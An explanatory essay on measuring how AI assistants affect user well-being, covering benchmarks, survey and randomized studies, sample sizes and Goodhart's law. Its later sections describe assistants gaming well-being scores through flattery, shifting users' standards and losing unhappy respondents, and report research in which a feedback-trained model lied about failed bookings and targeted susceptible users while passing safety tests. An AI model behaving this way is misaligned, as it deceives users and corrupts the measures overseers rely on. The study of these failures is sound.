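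To check the judge, the researchers asked human experts to review some of its decisions. The majority of the experts agreed with it in 83.3% of cases. Some agreement happens by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.667 implies that the judge and the experts would agree 50% of the time by chance. The judge therefore achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over chance, but disagreed with the experts in one case out of six. Checking the judge against experts is an advance on the Flourishing AI Benchmark. It is evidence that the judge can recognise a behaviour, but not that the behaviour is good or bad for users.

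The models' ranking depends on the weights. Suppose model P shows 75% of desirable behaviours and avoids 45% of undesirable ones, while model Q scores 65% and 57%. With equal weights, Q leads by 61 to 60. If desirable behaviours count twice as much, P leads by 65 to about 62. Even with equal weights, avoiding undesirable behaviours affects the ranking more than showing desirable ones, because the ten models differed by 38.6 percentage points on the first and only 15.9 on the second.

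ImpactBench summarises its results in an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades for things like promoting agency and avoiding sycophancy. The project's website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, says that most benchmarks measure what models do, "not what they do to us". This is also true of ImpactBench, because its adult and teenage users are simulations with no well-being for a model to improve or damage. Food labels have a firmer basis, since researchers have studied what salt and sugar do to people who eat them. Some of ImpactBench's metrics draw on studies of people, but a better grade doesn't establish that a model leaves its users better off. The site links each score to its metrics and transcripts, so readers can check what a grade means.

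### Why the validation does not transfer

Researchers validated the flourishing measure by studying people's answers to it. The Flourishing AI Benchmark has different questions, a different scoring method and no human respondents, so none of that evidence applies to its scores. Likewise, the evidence validating the WHOQOL would not apply to a benchmark that borrowed its domains.

For comparison, laboratories can show that a blood test for vitamin D is accurate, but that would not make it accurate to rate cookbooks by how often they mention vitamin D. A cookbook could mention the vitamin on every page and still have unappealing recipes.

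A high benchmark score leads to a better life only if users ask about the kinds of problems in the benchmark, the advice suits circumstances the judge has no information about, and users act on it. A suggestion to phone an old friend may score well but won't help a user who never makes the call. Conversely, an assistant that finishes someone's tax return in ten minutes may give them a free evening with their family without mentioning relationships.

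The Flourishing AI Benchmark's developers recognise this limit. Hilliard and colleagues write that finding out whether people flourish because of a model's advice would require following them over time. Skytland and colleagues say that the benchmark doesn't measure effects on behaviour or spiritual life. Gloo is less careful on its website, where it says that the benchmark evaluates how a model's responses "help people flourish".

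The reasons for including a good in a well-being instrument also apply when testing AI models. If friendship matters to people, an assistant should consider it when someone asks about moving to another city, and a benchmark can test whether it does. The developer could use a benchmark to find replies from version A or B that encourage something dangerous or ignore an obvious downside for the user's family. It could then report that B's replies mentioned relationships more often than A's, but not that B's users had better relationships.

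### Evidence that would connect the two

A benchmark would become a credible measure of benefit if users of higher-scoring models also did better on the original questionnaire. To test this, the developer could make several versions of its assistant with clearly different benchmark scores, randomly assign consenting users to them, and give everyone the flourishing questionnaire at the start and after two months. It would then check whether users of the higher-scoring versions improved more.

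Two versions would not be enough, because the benchmark would have a 50% chance of picking the better one by luck. With five versions, it would have a 1 in 120 chance of getting the whole order right by luck. Adding more users would make each version's average more precise, but the test would still need several versions because the claim is about how well the benchmark ranks them.

The versions should also be equally capable. Models that score well on the Flourishing AI Benchmark tend to be good at exams, partly because the benchmark includes exam questions. People may benefit from a more capable assistant whatever it says about flourishing. The developer could reduce this problem by giving one model different instructions instead of comparing different models. It could also check whether an ordinary knowledge test predicts users' gains as well as the benchmark does. If it does, the judges'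 scores for flourishing add nothing useful.

Even a strong result would apply only to the kinds of users and versions of the assistant in the study. A weak result would be harder to interpret, because the benchmark might give high scores to the wrong replies, or the assistant might affect people's lives too little for a 12-question survey to detect in two months.

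## Measuring what AI use does to people's scores

Several research teams have surveyed users of AI assistants about their well-being and recorded how the answers changed. The developer can use these results to estimate how large an effect to expect, and therefore how many users it needs to compare versions A and B.

### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users about their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, then surveyed 624 of them again in September. It also had an AI interview participants and compared their answers with records of how they had used Claude. About 70% said in March that their lives were going well or very well. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's report, this roughly matches results for the United States and the world in the World Values Survey. Claude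 could still have an effect, since its users may have been more or less satisfied than other people before they started using it.

Minutes spent on Claude.ai, days active, number of conversations and time since joining were almost unrelated to all four measures. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users didn't score noticeably lower, although these groups were small. Heavier users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives, but this may be because higher earners use it more and are more satisfied anyway. An average close to zero can also occur when use helps some people and harms others.

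How deliberately people used AI was more closely related to well-being. Anthropic asked people whether using AI was a considered choice, whether they felt in control of how much they used it, and whether they sometimes opened it out of habit. Scores for deliberate use correlated at 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the scores have in common, about 13% for self-knowledge and 3% for life satisfaction.

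These correlations may partly come from people who give high ratings to everything. When Anthropic adjusted for that habit, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships held up better than the other two. The self-knowledge questions also overlap with the questions about deliberate use. One asks whether people rely on their own judgment when making decisions, so someone who prides themselves on thinking for themselves would score high on both scales.

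The correlations also don't show what causes what. Anthropic suggests that people who feel cut off from others may open an AI assistant by reflex when they could have asked a friend for help. If so, poor relationships lead to less deliberate use, and a reminder to use Claude more deliberately might not improve a user's friendships.

### Capability ratings and lost skills

Capability was the only one of the four measures that changed significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27. The question with the largest drop, 0.12 points, was about building new skills and knowledge. Because this question is about growth, someone who learned a lot in their first months with Claude and less afterwards could give a lower rating despite being more skilled than before. Anthropic also thinks people may have felt they were improving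 more slowly.

Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall in self-rated capability. Those who used it more over the six months rated their capability slightly higher, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). Many young people start a course or a job in September, which could make them feel less capable for a while. Without a comparison group that didn't use Claude, Anthropic can't separate such causes from the effects of AI.

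Claude also changed during the study, so people used several versions of it between the two surveys. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies, meaning replies that flattered the user or agreed too readily. By September the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%.

The interviews raise a more serious doubt about the capability scale, which is that it may miss the loss of skills. Of the 535 people who discussed their skills, 80% said they had improved a skill or gained a new one, 29% had handed a skill over to AI, and 15% had let one decline. Those who had gained skills rated their overall capability higher, but people who had handed over a skill or let one decline did not rate theirs significantly lower than others did.

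Anthropic's explanation is that people may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. A programmer who can no longer write code line by line, but finishes the same projects with Claude, may feel as capable as ever. The loss would show only when Claude was unavailable or made a mistake that the programmer had to find. Such dependence may be common, since 69% of the new skills people described involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of improvements to existing skills.

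The finding has two other possible explanations. Only about 80 of the 535 people reported a decline, and comparing them with the other 455 can reliably detect only a difference of at least about a third of a standard deviation. Smaller losses of confidence could have gone unnoticed. Some people may also have lost skills they no longer needed, in which case an unchanged rating would be accurate.

A skills test would help distinguish these explanations, but the well-being study didn't include one. *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports an earlier Anthropic experiment that did, with 52 software developers. Those randomly assigned to work with AI scored lower on a comprehension test, except when they used the AI for explanations instead of delegating the work to it.

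### Taking the assistant away

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of AI from the differences between heavy and light users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

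The researchers asked the comparison group to abstain for a day because, if only one group had given anything up, its members might have guessed that they were expected to feel better and answered accordingly. The one-day break made the two groups' experience more alike, though participants still knew how long they had to abstain.

Loneliness, measured with questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more social support and more meetings in person, even though 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not company. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Similarly, in Anthropic's interviews, 7% of the 578 people who discussed their relationships said they now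 turned to AI instead of asking other people for help.

The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. The extra money might have raised their scores, though the groups did not differ significantly in emotional state, where one might expect to see that effect first.

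Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and now felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 each. The difference in competence seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that people who increased their use of Claude felt slightly more capable. Zhao and colleagues' evidence is stronger in that they assigned people at random. But only 442 people answered the follow-up, and the difference in competence had not been significant when the break ended. Both studies relied on self-ratings, so neither shows whether anyone's skills changed.

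The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of starting to use AI, because people who stop for two weeks keep the habits they formed while using it and know they can soon go back. Everyone in the study was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably excluded the people who depended on it most. A user who relies on an assistant to read letters in a foreign language might have fared much worse than the participants did.

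### Comparing one chatbot with another

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs an experiment that gives different versions to different people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

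On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone having a lonely month might well talk for longer.

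Comparing people with equal usage undoes part of the random assignment if the version they were assigned affects how much they use it. In the voice results, among people with the same daily usage, those with either voice were less lonely at the end than those who typed. But the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Matching people at six minutes a day therefore compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen text users. If version A encouraged longer conversations than version B, the developer should compare everyone assigned to A with everyone assigned to B, whatever their usage.

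Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested something close to the choice between A and B. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day or were in a comparison group without one. One chatbot agreed with users, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

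In a separate study, the researchers let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best. A developer that relied on users' immediate preferences would therefore pick the chatbot that left people less satisfied with their friends and family three weeks later.

People who used the agreeable chatbot spent no less time with others, so Ibrahim and colleagues think users' perceptions changed rather than their behaviour. People who feel easily understood by a chatbot may come to expect more from conversation, which would be a case of response shift. Their friendships may be no worse than before, but people who enjoy their friendships less have arguably still lost something. The main comparisons are also between chatbots, as Ruan and colleagues point out, so a developer can't tell from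 the 0.19-point gap whether using either one is better than using none.

Other trials have found little or no effect on well-being. In 2025, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published a trial with about 2,300 people in Britain. Some spent 20 minutes asking GPT-4o for advice about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. About three quarters of those who received advice later said they had followed it, but after two to three weeks their well-being was no higher than the comparison group's. However, the trial tested only a single conversation, and both groups talked to an AI, so it can't show how using one compares with not using one.

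*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of using a companion chatbot with 21 days of playing word games. It found no significant overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had affected their relationships, but this correlation within the chatbot group could reflect existing differences between participants.

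### How many users a comparison needs

The largest of these effects are around 0.2 standard deviations, and several are 0.1 or less. Given how much flourishing scores vary in Poland or Brazil, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be about 0.15 points on the scale from 0 to 10. That is a tenth of the gap between employed and unemployed Americans.

To detect a true difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, the developer needs about

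*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people in each. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% two-sided test, which limits the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For *d* = 0.1 the formula gives about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in all. Because *d* is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number.

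The developer needs fewer participants if it also surveys everyone before the study begins. Much of the variation in final scores comes from lasting differences between people, and the first survey lets the developer adjust for them. If first and final scores correlate at *r*, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − *r*². The table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.8, within the range of 0.66 to 0.87 that Harper and colleagues found when people answered the WHOQOL-BREF twice.

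| True difference (standard deviations) | People per group, final survey only | People per group, with a first survey (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 140 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 63 |

Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of at least 0.3. They could detect a smaller one because they surveyed participants up to five times and analysed changes within each person. But when a study has too few participants to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, because estimates near the true value often fall short of the significance threshold. The true effect on loneliness may therefore be below 0.10, and a developer planning its own study should allow for that.

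### Why broad scores respond weakly

A broad instrument shrinks a small effect because it averages the part of life that changed with many that didn't. Suppose version B raises users' answers to the two relationship questions in the 12-question flourishing measure by half a point each and changes nothing else. If relationship scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the effect is 0.25 standard deviations, which the developer could detect with about 250 people per group and no first survey. The overall average would rise by only 0.08 points. If that average has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the effect would be 0.06 standard deviations, and the developer would need about 5,100 people per group.

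The same thing may have happened in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Besides loneliness, they measured broader psychological well-being with questions from a published inventory of thriving, and found no significant effect on it. They suggest that giving up AI affects people's social lives more than the rest of their well-being, at least within two weeks. But the effect on broader well-being could also have been too small to detect with 625 people.

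Broad instruments also ask about many things an assistant can't affect, such as transport and pollution. Illness, a new baby or a bad landlord can change people's answers far more than a few minutes of conversation a day. Random assignment spreads such events roughly evenly between A and B, but they still add variation that makes a small effect harder to detect.

Finding no difference is informative only if the study was large enough. With 1,570 people in each group and no baseline survey, the margin of error is about ±0.07 standard deviations, so a developer that found no difference at all could reasonably rule out a large benefit or harm to the average user. With 100 people per group, the margin would be ±0.28, and the same result would rule out very little. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations on millions of users might still matter a good deal, but few studies could detect it.

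### People who stop answering

Many people drop out of studies that last for months. Only 28% of the people in Anthropic's March survey answered again in September. *Living with AI Companions* kept 439 of its 1,182 Character.AI users, or 37%, over about a year. At Anthropic's rate, the developer would have to start with about 5,500 people per group to end up with 1,570.

A larger starting sample doesn't help if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose half of an assistant's users feel just as capable after six months and the other half rate themselves 0.2 points lower. The true average falls by 0.1. If 36% of the first half answer the second survey but only 20% of the second half do, the average among those who answer falls by 0.07. Unhappy users might instead be more likely to answer, which would exaggerate the fall.

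Dropout damages an experiment most when it differs between groups. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey of the break, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for this in two ways and got similar results, but these adjustments work only if the data they collected explain who left. Still, dropout alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect. By a rough calculation, that would require the extra people who left the one-day group to have been about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed.

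In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey no longer used chatbots, and the researchers kept them in the main analysis with their chatbot use recorded as zero. A developer that surveys only active users would miss people who quit because the assistant upset them or because it had solved their problem. It should survey everyone it assigned to A or B, including people who have cancelled their accounts.

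Most of the experiments lasted two to four weeks, which is long enough for loneliness to change but probably too short for a friendship to fade or a professional skill to disappear. More participants drop out of longer studies, and the product is likely to change while they run, as Claude did. One compromise is a short experiment with a small paid group that the developer keeps surveying for a year or more. The developer would have to keep the group on the versions it first assigned, or it could no longer use the later answers to compare A with B.

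### Choosing the scales

Fang et al. and Zhao et al. chose established scales for loneliness and other specific outcomes over the WHOQOL-BREF or the flourishing measure. This makes sense when researchers already suspect a particular effect, because several questions on one subject measure it more precisely than one or two do.

Narrow scales can't show whether users are better off overall. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks may become less lonely but fall behind at work. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working hours, but they didn't test how much people got done in that time. Some narrow scales also can't be used to compare users with non-users. Fang and colleagues asked how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot, which people without a chatbot could not sensibly answer.

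Anthropic wrote its own questions, which drew criticism. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a Rutgers public health researcher, who told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". New questions are easier to defend for deliberate AI use, which has few established scales, than for capability or relationships, which have several. With an established capability scale, Anthropic could have compared the 0.09-point fall with changes in other populations. Such a scale might still have missed lost skills, because people who count the AI's abilities as their own would probably do so on any questionnaire.

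Using many scales also makes false positives more likely. If the developer tested each of the 12 flourishing questions separately at the 5% level, and the answers were independent, it would have a 46% chance of finding at least one difference between two identical assistants. The answers are correlated, which lowers that chance but doesn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues registered their main outcomes in advance and corrected most of the others for the number of tests.

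For versions A and B, the developer could name satisfaction with relationships as its main outcome before the study starts, since B's frankness is most likely to affect that. It could add the 12 flourishing questions to check for large changes elsewhere, and test a few hundred users on a skill they often delegate to the AI. If satisfaction with relationships rose under B and the flourishing average didn't change, the developer could claim an improvement in that one area and report the margin of error for the rest.

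## How optimising a well-being score can break it

So far the developer has used its survey to compare two finished versions of an assistant. It could also use the survey to pick the highest-scoring of many versions, or train a model to raise the scores directly. Either would make the score a target, a use the survey's validation didn't cover.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social statistics. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with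 finding it independently.

According to Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example. The French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The number of tails no longer showed how many rats had died, as Goodhart's law would predict, and the bounty gave people a reason to keep rats alive, which is the kind of distortion Campbell's law describes.

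Neither law explains how a measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Choosing the highest score also selects for errors that happen to raise it (regressional). Extreme scores may lie outside the range where the measure tracked the goal (extremal). Someone may change the measure without changing the goal (causal), or another party with different aims may exploit it (adversarial). These mechanisms often occur together. For a well-being survey, it is more useful to ask what could raise scores without making users better off: noise, neglect of goods the survey omits, influence on people's answers, and unhappy users leaving.

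### Noise

Suppose the developer tests 100 versions of its assistant. Their true effects on users' well-being average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 (in units of the standard deviation of users' scores). If the developer surveys 400 users of each version, chance adds an error of about the same size:

measured effect = true effect + error

The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured gain will be about 0.18. But half of the variance in measured effects is error, and picking the highest value favours positive errors, so the winner's expected true gain is only about 0.09.

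Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It is the least harmful of the four problems, because the winning version is still better than the average one. Even with perfect measurement, the developer could expect a gain of only about 0.125 from the best of the 100.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat and recommends Bayesian statistics. In this example, the developer would multiply the measured gain by the share of variation that comes from true effects, which is 0.5. The developer has to estimate that share because it can't observe true effects. A simpler check is to survey a new group of people who use the winning version, because its luck is unlikely to repeat. Surveying 1,600 users of each version in the first place would raise the winner's expected true gain to about 0.11.

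These reassuring figures hold only if very large errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extreme. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The strong form is more likely when extreme gaps are frequent.

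Suppose one of the 100 versions flatters users. It lowers their well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, but the flattery inflates their survey answers by 0.3, so the measured gain is 0.2 before sampling error. With 400 users per version, the flattering version would win about two times in three. Surveying more users would make it win more often. With no sampling error, the best of the other versions would usually score about 0.125, and the flattering one would almost always win.

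### Goods the score omits

Even a score with no noise can fail if it leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a mathematical model of a person who cares about several goods and a machine that optimises a score covering only some of them. They prove that if the machine keeps optimising this score, the person eventually ends up worse off than at the start, possibly far worse.

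The proof assumes that more of each good is always better for the person, but that resources are limited, so past some point more of one good means less of another. It also assumes that the machine pushes the score as high as it can go, and that large enough changes in any direction are either impossible or bad for the person. This last condition holds, for instance, if each further gain in a good adds less and less value for the resources it takes. Finally, at least one good left out of the score must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage.

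The theorem holds because, as long as some of an omitted good remains, the machine can give up a little of it and use the resources to produce more of a good that the score includes. The score rises each time. If the process settles down, every omitted good ends up at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the score includes only the first two. Community well-being is by far the hardest of the four to measure. As the system optimises the score, the total value of all four rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two of the four the score includes.

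An assistant could trade users' independent judgement for reported satisfaction in the same way. Suppose it divides its conversations between reassuring people, which raises satisfaction, and helping them think problems through, which improves judgement, both with diminishing returns. The table uses the resource limit from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, in which the squares of the amounts of each good add up to at most 100.

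| Share of conversation spent on reassurance | Reported satisfaction | Independent judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80% | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

A developer that measured only satisfaction would see steady improvement from the first row to the last. Up to the second row, the developer would be right that users were better off, because the total rises too. Researchers who validated the satisfaction score on assistants in that range would correctly find that more satisfied users were better off. The relationship reverses only when the assistant goes further than any they had studied, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal case. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is hard to anticipate and may come with little or no warning.

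In the table, the damage stops at 10 because judgement can't fall below zero. Real losses could be worse than a simple sum suggests, because someone with no independent judgement left might believe whatever the assistant told them, including about their money or medicine.

A well-being score can also leave out what is good for other people. All the questionnaires ask about the user's own life, so harm to a partner or colleague affects the score only if the user notices and minds. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which sycophantic models reduced people's intentions to help others and made them more dependent on the AI. A user who no longer feels any need to apologise after a quarrel might be more content even though the other person is less content.

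The theorem shows what optimising a fixed target eventually does, but not how soon. Improving one good often improves another. Someone who sleeps better may have more energy for friends, so an assistant could improve both for a long time before improving one meant worsening the other. Developers also don't optimise one unchanging score to its limit, since they release new products, change their goals and respond to complaints. The result gives reason to expect trouble from prolonged optimisation, but it doesn't predict that the next version of an assistant will do harm.

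### When governments maximise happiness

Economists debated whether governments should maximise a well-being score before anyone proposed such scores for AI. Jeremy Bentham wanted policy to maximise happiness as early as 1789, but nobody could measure it. Surveys later seemed to solve that problem, which made maximising a national average look feasible. In *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, Frey and Stutzer (2011) argue against it, although they are happiness researchers and think the surveys measure well-being reasonably well.

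Their main objection is that a government judged by an index has a reason to manipulate it. It could change the weights, leave out prisoners or people with mental illness, or introduce a new index when the old one looks bad. Governments have done such things with other statistics. In the 1980s, the British government tied its headline unemployment figure to the number of people claiming benefits. All but one of the many rule changes that followed lowered the figure.

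Citizens also have incentives to misreport their happiness. If unhappy regions received more public money, people there would have a reason to report less happiness than they felt. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, add that a left-wing voter under a right-wing government might give a low answer as a protest, and a supporter of the government might give a high one. People face no penalty for misreporting, since nobody can check how happy they are. Frey and Gallus conclude that people can no longer trust a national happiness index once it becomes a policy goal.

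That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They show that governments and citizens would have motives to distort the index, and that governments have distorted figures for debt and unemployment. They don't report a case of anyone distorting a happiness index, or estimate how large the distortion would be. Frey and Stutzer more cautiously suggest that an agency as independent as a central bank could collect the data, which might limit manipulation, though they note that this is untested.

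Another of their objections would hold even if everybody were honest. Suppose courts set compensation for car accidents by how much happiness the victims lose. People who adapt quickly to an injury would receive less than people who adapt slowly, for the same physical harm. No happiness formula can settle whether this is fair. An assistant trained to maximise average scores would face the same issue. It could raise the average more by helping a user whose answers change easily than by helping one who bears chronic pain without complaint, even if the second needed help more.

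In an earlier article, *Happiness and public choice* (2010), Frey and Stutzer complain that maximising aggregate happiness reduces citizens to "metric stations". They think people should help decide what policy is for, and a survey that only measures their happiness gives them no say in that. Users of an assistant could make the same complaint if its developer collected their well-being scores but never asked whether they wanted those scores maximised.

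### An assistant that talks to its respondents

Governments can influence survey answers only indirectly. Frey and Gallus mention question order and the media's effect on the national mood. An assistant may talk to each respondent every day, including the day of the survey, and could affect their answers in at least three ways.

An assistant could lift users' moods shortly before they take the survey, with a joke or a reminder of something that went well. Passing moods probably have only a small effect on ratings of life as a whole. But the true differences between versions of an assistant are also likely to be small, so even a small effect of mood could determine which version scores highest.

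A longer-lasting method is to change the standard people use, as version A did when it told the woman with a controlling husband that all marriages involve compromise. Encouraging flattering self-descriptions could also raise people's ratings of their own character. The user doesn't lie in either case, so checks for careless or dishonest answers wouldn't detect the change.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. The teacher does this deliberately, but an assistant can come to inflate well-being scores without anyone planning it. If training rewards responses that precede high survey scores, and flattery precedes them more often than honest advice does, the model will become more flattering.

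An assistant could distort people's survey answers more than a government could. A minister who tells the country that life is improving has to say much the same thing to everyone, and journalists and opposition parties can reply. An assistant can adjust what it says to each person, in private, and learn from millions of conversations what works on whom. An independent statistics agency could stop the developer from tampering with the data, but the assistant would already have influenced the answers before the agency collected them.

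The developer has some advantages over a citizen who suspects the government. With users' consent, it can search transcripts for attempts to influence the survey. It can also hide the survey's date and questions from the assistant. Neither measure would reliably catch an assistant that encouraged low expectations all year round, because that can look like ordinary comfort, and sometimes it is ordinary comfort, as with the man who accepts an incurable illness.

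### Unhappy users who leave

A score can also rise because different people are answering. Suppose 900 of an assistant's 1,000 users rate their lives 7 and the other 100 rate theirs 3. The average is 6.6. If half of the unhappy group stop using the assistant and the developer surveys only current users, the average rises to 6.79, though nobody's life has improved. The increase is about 0.16 standard deviations, more than the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured at the end of two weeks without AI.

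The average score can rise even if nobody leaves. Suppose all 1,000 people stay, and at first 30% of each group answer the survey. A new version then irritates the unhappy users, perhaps by being constantly cheerful, and only 20% of them reply. The average among those who answer rises from 6.6 to 6.72.

Frey and Gallus describe how a government could deliberately raise its well-being score by changing who answers the survey. It could exclude prisoners and include tourists, or send reminders to people who are probably happy but not to non-respondents in areas of high unemployment. Training an assistant on the score could produce a similar result unintentionally. If short, cold replies to distressed people made them less likely to answer the next survey, training would reward those replies.

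Penalising the assistant whenever someone leaves would encourage it to keep people from leaving, even though some leave because it solved their problem or sent them to a counsellor. That would bring back the engagement target that the well-being score was meant to replace. It is better to follow up everyone who started, as the previous section recommended for experiments. This removes the effect of cancelled accounts but not of refusals to answer, which could be the larger problem, since most people in Anthropic's study skipped the second survey.

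### Evidence from training on user feedback

There seems to be no published case of a developer training an assistant directly on the WHOQOL, the flourishing measure or a similar questionnaire. One obstacle is that a survey after two months gives a single result for what may be hundreds of replies, without showing which of them helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest training another model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and using the predictions as more frequent feedback. The assistant would then be optimising a prediction of a survey answer, which adds another way for its score to improve without the user benefiting.

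The closest evidence comes from training on users' immediate reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests, but within a few rounds it was doing serious harm. It learned to encourage simulated users who wanted support for taking drugs or committing theft. It also learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

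The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved appropriately with the other 98%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

A well-being score offers a similar incentive. If an assistant could raise the answers of the most suggestible 2% of users by 4 points, the overall average would rise by 0.08. Raising everybody's answers to the two relationship questions in the 12-question flourishing measure by half a point each would increase the average by about as much, but would probably be much harder.

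Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, improved the model's results on safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder for the filtering model to recognise as a problem.

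When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, but a developer still can't take a model's stated concern for users as evidence that the training is working.

The study's main weakness is that language models played the users, following the researchers' instructions. The results therefore show what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real people do. The researchers argue, plausibly, that real users are at least sometimes short-sighted or unable to see an assistant's mistakes. They also found the same pattern in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, though these too are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

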